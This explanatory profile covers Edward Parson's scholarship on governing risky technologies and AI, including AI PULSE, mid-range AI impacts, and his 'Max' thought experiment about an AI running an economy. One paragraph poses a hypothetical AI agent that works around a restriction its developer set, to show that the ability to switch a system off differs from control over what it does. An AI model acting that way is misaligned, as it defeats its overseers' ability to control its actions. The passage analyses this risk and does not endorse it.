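Parson supported this with a deliberately macabre comparison. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards, with a projected 4,000 more deaths from cancer, while American coal plants were causing 13,200 deaths a year in 2010. The United States could replace those plants with Soviet-style reactors, he wrote, suffer three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. On these figures it would save only about 1,100, though it would save thousands with one or two disasters a year. He did not count nuclear waste or the diversion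 of material for weapons among the successes.

Some scientific experiments might themselves cause a catastrophe. In the 1970s, some biologists feared that experiments combining DNA from different organisms could release something dangerous. Researchers paused the work, assessed the risk and resumed with stricter laboratory safety. They knew very little about the danger, but control was easier because public agencies funded much of the work and the scientists formed a small, well-connected community. No disaster followed, though Parson admits that this could have been luck.

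### Risks that societies have managed badly

CFCs were already in wide use when chemists discovered that they could deplete the ozone layer. When a new way of causing harm is discovered like this, honest scientific doubt gets mixed up with the arguments of companies that have money at stake, and regulators may lack the powers they need. Parson concluded that a new mechanism of harm is a better warning of trouble than a new technology.

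Other risks depend mostly on how people respond. Climate engineering is an example because the mere belief that cheap cooling is available might weaken the political case for cutting emissions, and studying the particles can't show whether that will happen. Controls on the technology may also fail to address the problem. Controls on behaviour are harder to enforce and more likely to restrict people's freedom. Parson suggested the history of gun control as a comparison.

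Parson's last group consists of technologies that nobody can define clearly, including AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and, again, climate engineering. People apply each name to many different methods and uses, and then argue about the name. A law written in those terms could restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Researchers had easily got round clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. Parson thought this group might simply be an extreme case of risks that depend on how people respond.

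### The remedies and what they would cost

Parson expected the hard cases to become more common because human activity was putting more pressure on natural systems that scientists did not fully understand, and because fields such as AI and genetic engineering were giving people powers with a very wide range of uses.

He suggested that risk assessments should allow more speculation. Assessors would ask how people might want to use a new capability, without waiting for the level of proof scientists normally expect, and would say how uncertain they were. Governments would also have to act earlier and accept that some controls would prove too strict. They might even restrict research likely to produce dangerous capabilities that would be hard to control later. His example was gene-editing kits, already on sale for about $200. If thousands of hobbyists could design microbes at home, governments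 would have to intervene before the tools spread or hope that nothing went wrong.

Since officials would often be wrong, they would need the power to loosen controls as well as tighten them. Parson also wanted to give expert agencies more authority, including some power to decide which technologies the rules cover.

Parson acknowledged that his proposal would have serious drawbacks. Companies and researchers would need a way to challenge decisions made on weak evidence. Some power would move from elected bodies to experts, which raises questions of accountability and democratic legitimacy. Governments would also give up the usual presumption that research may proceed unless there is a strong reason to stop it. He presented the proposal as a middle way between ineffective regulation and the broad bans some people were already demanding, including in AI.

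The article is weakest on how to choose which research to restrict. Parson has spent years defending small solar geoengineering experiments against people who want to stop that technology early. His two positions are compatible, since he wants government oversight in both cases, but his six categories don't specify which experiments a regulator should allow.

### The two grants of 2017

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made both grants. The first, in March 2017, was $776,095 for climate engineering governance. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA — Climate Engineering Governance* (2017), Parson planned to hire one or two fellows for three years, publish research and hold meetings with policymakers. The Emmett Institute (2021) reported that by January 2021 the project had produced more than 50 publications and held a summer school in Canada with 60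 participants and a workshop for about 25 senior California officials and experts.

The AI grant of $1,536,222 followed in May and was almost twice as large. Parson led the work with Richard Re, then an assistant professor at the law school. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes a similar plan, with two fellows for three years, academic papers, meetings and workshops. Open Philanthropy made the grant through its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and the work became AI PULSE, the law school's project on AI's effects on society.

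Parson later discussed this work on the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You*. The notes for the second part of the interview mention regulation, the longer-term consequences of AI and what it is like to work on PULSE, but not why he began working on AI, so his motives have to be inferred.

His interest in extreme technological risks predated the grants. In 2007 he reviewed *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner's book on the subject, and the 2016 article mentions AI, but only in passing. In his February 2017 proposal on climate engineering, he didn't mention AI but asked what lessons the control of other risky technologies might offer. He probably came to see AI as another case of a problem he was already studying, and the funder's interest in AI made a large project possible. The grant descriptions don't record whether Parson, Re or Open Philanthropy first suggested it.

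## What has Parson argued about AI?

Parson's main argument about AI is that it could transform a society long before it outthinks people, while people still control it. He thought most researchers were neglecting this possibility. He and his colleagues made the general argument in 2019, and in 2020 he examined an extreme case, an AI that runs a whole economy. Most of his known work on AI dates from those two years.

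In a 2019 interview with Amii, an AI research institute in Edmonton, Parson said that his partial scientific training had always made him curious about how technology changes and whether societies can get its benefits while limiting its harms. He called this "the bridge to thinking about AI" (*UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute*).

### The workshop and the summer institute

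AI PULSE, the project funded by the 2017 grant, held a workshop called "AI in Strategic Context" in May 2018. The project's website opened in March 2019 with eight pieces from the workshop, according to UCLA Law (2019). *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) was an introduction. The other seven were papers by people from different fields, whom the organisers had encouraged to speculate more than they would for their scholarly peers. Sterbenz and Trager used game theory to study how autonomous weapons might affect crises and conflicts. Grotto looked for lessons in the fight over genetically modified organisms, which the United States and the European Union handled very differently. Marchant thought conventional regulation was unlikely in the near term and proposed "soft law", meaning standards and codes of conduct that courts cannot enforce.

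That July, AI PULSE and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research brought 80 researchers, professionals and advanced students to Edmonton for a summer institute on AI and society. Parson ran it with Alona Fyshe and Dan Lizotte, two Canadian colleagues from the technical side of AI. *Artificial Intelligence’s Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, 2019) describes a first day of expert briefings, after which participants pitched twelve projects, picked eight and worked on them for a day and a half. The groups published their results within weeks, and the organisers cheerfully called them half-baked.

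One group studied navigation apps. Each app is designed to minimise its own driver's travel time, but when thousands of drivers take the same shortcut, the traffic ends up in residential streets. City planners knew about this problem, but the apps' objective did not account for it. The organisers drew the wider lesson that institutions often do useful things outside their official mission, as armies do when they train young people from poor backgrounds, and that software that optimises only the official mission may destroy these other benefits.

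### Why AI is hard to govern

Parson wrote the introduction to the workshop papers with Richard Re and two research fellows, Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide. They expected AI to be harder to govern than other contentious technologies, for reasons that were likely to last.

AI is weakly defined, a problem Parson had already raised in 2016, so it's difficult to define a regulator's authority over it. AI is also foundational, since it can transform other fields of research and be used in almost any activity, much like electricity. Many of the leading systems are opaque, so even experts struggle to explain how they produce their results. In the Amii interview, Parson called AI "the weirdest technology in the world" because nobody knows what it is.

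These traits make the knowledge-control dilemma worse, because regulators may not know what AI is or roughly who will use it. In the early years of most technologies, they know at least that much, even if they don't yet know what harm the technology will do.

### Between today's products and superintelligence

In 2019 most research on AI's effects fell into two clusters. The larger dealt with products already in use or about to be, and familiar legal problems such as bias, privacy and liability. The smaller dealt with superintelligent machines that might threaten human survival. Parson and colleagues offered an explanation for the gap that they admitted was a little glib. Philosophers and technical AI researchers are comfortable with speculation and go straight to the endpoint, while most other disciplines frown on it and stick to evidence from the present and past.

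Parson was interested in the mid-range impacts of AI. An AI that advises a pharmacist, or even replaces one, makes a decision that somebody already makes. Parson and colleagues put the start of the mid-range at the point where AI does more than this. It might do an existing job on such a scale that it takes power away from the people who had it. It might do something that no single person or organisation does now, such as the work of a market, or something that nobody does at all. Their examples include AI that takes over parts of legislatures or courts, and AI that is very good at persuading people, whether to live more healthily or to be obedient.

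The market example shows why the change could be so large. Nobody chooses the price of bread, so nobody has to justify it. If an AI set the price, people could ask who had made that decision and why.

The other boundary is human control. Mid-range AI isn't self-directed, and people still control its development and deployment "to a substantial degree." Parson and colleagues conceded that the extent of that control might be ambiguous in particular cases.

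A hypothetical case, not Parson's own, suggests a weakness in this condition. A company builds an AI agent and gives it a task, and the agent works around a restriction the company set, though the company can still switch it off. The agent would probably fit the 2019 condition, because people developed it and put it to work, even though it did something they had forbidden. The condition doesn't distinguish control over whether a system runs from control over what it does while running. The second kind of control would matter a great deal for an AI with a mid-range job, such as managing part of an economy, because that AI would be hard to switch off.

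### Studying the people who build and deploy AI

Parson and colleagues proposed studying AI's future effects by looking at decisions more than at algorithms. People decide whether to develop a capability, how to train and test it, and where to use it. A researcher can ask who these people are, what they want, what resources they have and how they expect their rivals to behave. The approach follows from an old finding in technology studies that a technology's effects depend heavily on how people develop and use it.

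They noted that the leading developers were not typical companies. Several were rich and secure enough to pay for research far from any product, and they had to please a small pool of talented people who might care more about science or virtuosity than profit. In China, commercial and state aims overlapped. One major developer, presumably OpenAI, was a nonprofit committed to social benefit, and the introduction left open what difference that would make. By September, Parson was citing OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure as a warning, because OpenAI had been unable to raise enough capital as a nonprofit.

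Parson, Lempert and colleagues gave that warning in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (2019), which came from Parson's own project at the summer institute. They asked what it would take for AI to make people both freer and more equal. Their central requirement was that an AI agent should serve its user faithfully, not the company that made it. A personal agent might bargain for its user, explain the user's legal rights or act as a coach. It would sometimes push back against an impulse, but the user would make the final decision.

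Most AI systems look for the option that scores highest on a single measure. Parson and his colleagues wanted them to use a method called robust decision-making, which instead looks for an option that works acceptably under many different assumptions about both the future and people's values. They admitted that its use in AI was hopeful speculation.

An agent's faithfulness to its user has a limit, since some users want to commit crimes. The agent would have to tell whether a user who asks for a secluded spot is planning a picnic or a murder. Funding is probably the harder problem, because these systems would threaten the profits of the companies with the most capital and would not make their builders rich. The group suggested philanthropy, crowdfunding and volunteers from the technology industry, but recognised that these usually provide much less than commercial investment.

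### An AI that runs the economy

Parson's most detailed work on AI is a thought experiment about central planning. In *Max* (2020), Parson asks whether an AI of that name could run an economy better than markets do.

The question comes from a long argument among economists. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not allocate resources sensibly, because the information they needed exists only in market prices. Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that this was impossible in practice, because conditions vary from place to place and constantly change. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange said that computers had made the task easy. Neither side could prove its case, because both were guessing about future technology.

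Parson avoids that guess by assuming that Max can do any computation the job requires. He makes no such assumption about data, which he calls the weakest link in the idea. He also assumes that people still choose what to buy, that goods are still scarce and that many people still work. At least at first, firms still exist and their managers make their own decisions. He then compares three versions of Max.

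Quantity Max works like an old-fashioned planner. It assigns each firm its supplies and production, and its unlimited computation makes all the numbers match. It still fails despite this computing power, because managers have interests of their own and information about their firms that Max lacks. They can cut quality, skim off supplies, mistreat workers or pollute. Max could issue more detailed orders, but that would defeat the purpose of having human managers.

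Price Max sets every price and lets firms decide how to respond. Managers have a reason to look for cheaper processes because they keep some of the profit. But to set prices, Max has to collect or estimate everything that markets now reveal about resources, technology and what people want. After that work, many of its prices would match the market's. Parson compares this to the Borges character who independently writes *Don Quixote*.

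Pigovian Max, the version Parson prefers, lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then adjusts it. If a sale harms outsiders, Max adds a charge equal to the harm, and if it benefits them, Max adds a subsidy. Economists call these Pigovian taxes and subsidies, after A. C. Pigou. They would look like a sales tax to the customer, except that the amount would vary by purchase and could be negative.

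To illustrate the charge with invented numbers, suppose that something costs $3 to make, sells for $3 and causes $1 of pollution damage to other people. Max adds $1, so the buyer pays $4. A customer who values the item at $5 still buys it, and the gain is larger than the damage. The charge deters a customer who values it at $3.50, who would otherwise have bought it and gained 50 cents while other people lost $1.

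Parson prefers this version because the market already supplies most of the information it needs, and because it lets people make their own bargains while still correcting harms that markets ignore. Max would also take the excess profits firms earn from market power, leaving them little reason to pursue monopolies. Parson expects relatively few goods, such as fossil fuels and toxic chemicals, to cause most of the harm, so Max might not interfere often. Where the charges were very large, Max could phase them in to avoid wrecking existing businesses.

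### A tax that doesn't stop trades

Parson suggests that Max could also raise taxes without discouraging any trade. In another invented example, a buyer would pay up to $10 for a chair and the seller would accept as little as $6, so the trade creates a surplus of $4. If Max takes $1, the buyer might pay $8.50 and the seller receive $7.50. Each is still $1.50 better off than without the trade, so it goes ahead.

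An ordinary $1 tax would do no damage there either. But it would stop the sale of another chair if the buyer would pay at most $6.50 and the seller wants at least $6, because that trade creates only 50 cents of value. Max could take 10 cents of that and leave the rest to the buyer and seller. This tax is separate from the pollution charge, which is meant to stop some trades.

But to set the tax, Max must know the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept. People would have good reason to hide this, and Parson acknowledges that the tax requires "aggressively individualized scrutiny". The tax might also discourage effort, which the chair example leaves out. A seller who spent months learning to make chairs for $6 did so to earn the surplus, and might not bother if Max were going to take most of it.

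### The problems Parson raises

Parson thinks companies already collect much of the production data Max would need, since firms such as Amazon plan huge operations with algorithms. He is less sure about tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but can't put into words. Consumer data is plentiful, but companies collect it to predict what people will buy, rather than to learn what is good for them. Under Pigovian Max, buyers and sellers who know an adjustment is coming may also manipulate the price they first agree on. Max would then have to check some prices by calculating them itself, as Price Max does, and would lose part of its advantage.

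Past planned economies were dull and rigid, but Max could encourage new products by adjusting prices slightly in their favour, and could reward inventors with prizes instead of patents. It might also do research itself, though Parson worries that a flood of machine inventions would discourage human creators. He adds that social and political innovation often starts with dissatisfaction, which a very smoothly run economy might reduce.

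**Liberty.** Max could treat the misery of badly managed workers as a harm and charge their employer for it, which Parson calls an "unhappy worker tax". It could just as easily charge people for being grumpy or for having an unpopular religion. Colleagues who had lived under the Soviet Union or similar states, or whose families had, gave Parson the sharpest warnings about this. Applying one adjustment to large groups of similar sales would be much less intrusive, but Max would then have to give up the tax on each trade's surplus.

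Max may not need a full definition of a good society if it only corrects clear market failures, but it would need one to do anything more ambitious, such as charging poor buyers less. Parson imagines that each person has a private AI assistant, "Mini-Max", which learns what that person really values and passes on only the information the larger system requires. Voters or legislators would then set four numbers for the whole economy that determine how much to favour the worst-off, how much weight to give the future, how cautiously to treat risk, and how to balance consumption against things like the environment.

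Four numbers are few enough for a public debate, but somebody would also have to decide what counts as a harm and how to measure it, and a small change in those decisions could be worth billions to an industry. Parson acknowledges the danger, writing that anyone who could change Max's goals even slightly would have unprecedented power. His safeguards are mostly transparency, vigilance and a right of appeal.

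Parson reaches no verdict on whether Max would be good or bad overall. His firmest conclusion concerns the present, in which private companies are already building many of Max's capabilities for their own purposes. He fears that these capabilities could concentrate power in a few hands even without a superintelligence. He therefore wants large, early public investment in AI for public purposes, which he says may be the paper's most radical suggestion.

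### The market critics

Defenders of free markets have replied that Max rests on a misunderstanding of what prices are. A July 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, reposted by Human Progress, names Parson as one of three advocates of AI planning. It argues that people create prices by bidding against each other with their own money, and entrepreneurs discover new ones by testing ideas that may fail, so prices don't already exist for a computer to collect. Boettke and Giguère make the same case in *Markets and Machines*, though they mention Parson only in a note. They argue that prices come from a process of discovery, and that the knowledge doesn't exist without that process.

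This objection is strong against Price Max but much weaker against Pigovian Max, which starts from prices that real buyers and sellers have agreed on with their own money. Parson acknowledges that he rejected the full calculation of prices partly for Hayek's reasons. The *Wall Street Journal* article describes Max as an overlay on markets but argues mainly against replacing them.

The critics still have two good points. The first is about harm. Clean air has no market price, so Max has to estimate its value. Governments already make such estimates when they weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. Parson calls their methods crude and is confident that Max could do better. That is plausible, but Max's estimates could be better than the governments' and still be wrong.

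Parson's answer to the second point, about profit, is less complete. High profits may come from a monopoly, or they may reward an idea that everyone else thought was foolish. Max is supposed to take the first kind and leave enough of the second to keep people trying. Parson admits that the boundary between normal returns and excess profit is contested and hard to observe, but thinks an approximate answer would do. If Max got it wrong too often, entrepreneurs would take fewer risks, and the market prices Max relies on would contain less information. Parson also assumes, but doesn't show, that people's bargains would stay informative once they knew Max would adjust them. A trial in a small part of an economy might test both assumptions, and Parson suggests limited versions, including one that works only in capital markets.

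### After 2020

AI PULSE seems to have stopped publishing after *Max*. eScholarship's *History by Item for January through April, 2025* (2025), a record of requests to the University of California's online archive, lists 18 titles under the law school's PULSE programme, which match the eight workshop pieces, the nine from the summer institute and *Max*. The list gives no publication dates, but the 2017 plan was for fellows to work for three years, which would fit an end in about 2020. It is unclear whether UCLA formally closed the project. People still read the papers. Marchant's paper on soft law had 557 requests in those four months, and *Max* had 56.

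Parson appears to have made few later statements of his own about AI. He reissued *Max* in October 2020 through the Cascade Institute, where he sat on the scientific advisory board. In a two-part interview on Artificial Intelligence and You, probably from early 2021, he also discussed where bias in AI comes from and how lawyers use the technology. His Union of Concerned Scientists biography, which probably dates from 2021 or later because it calls him faculty director, still lists AI among his research subjects. But his regular commentary since then has been on climate engineering, so his main arguments about AI predate ChatGPT.
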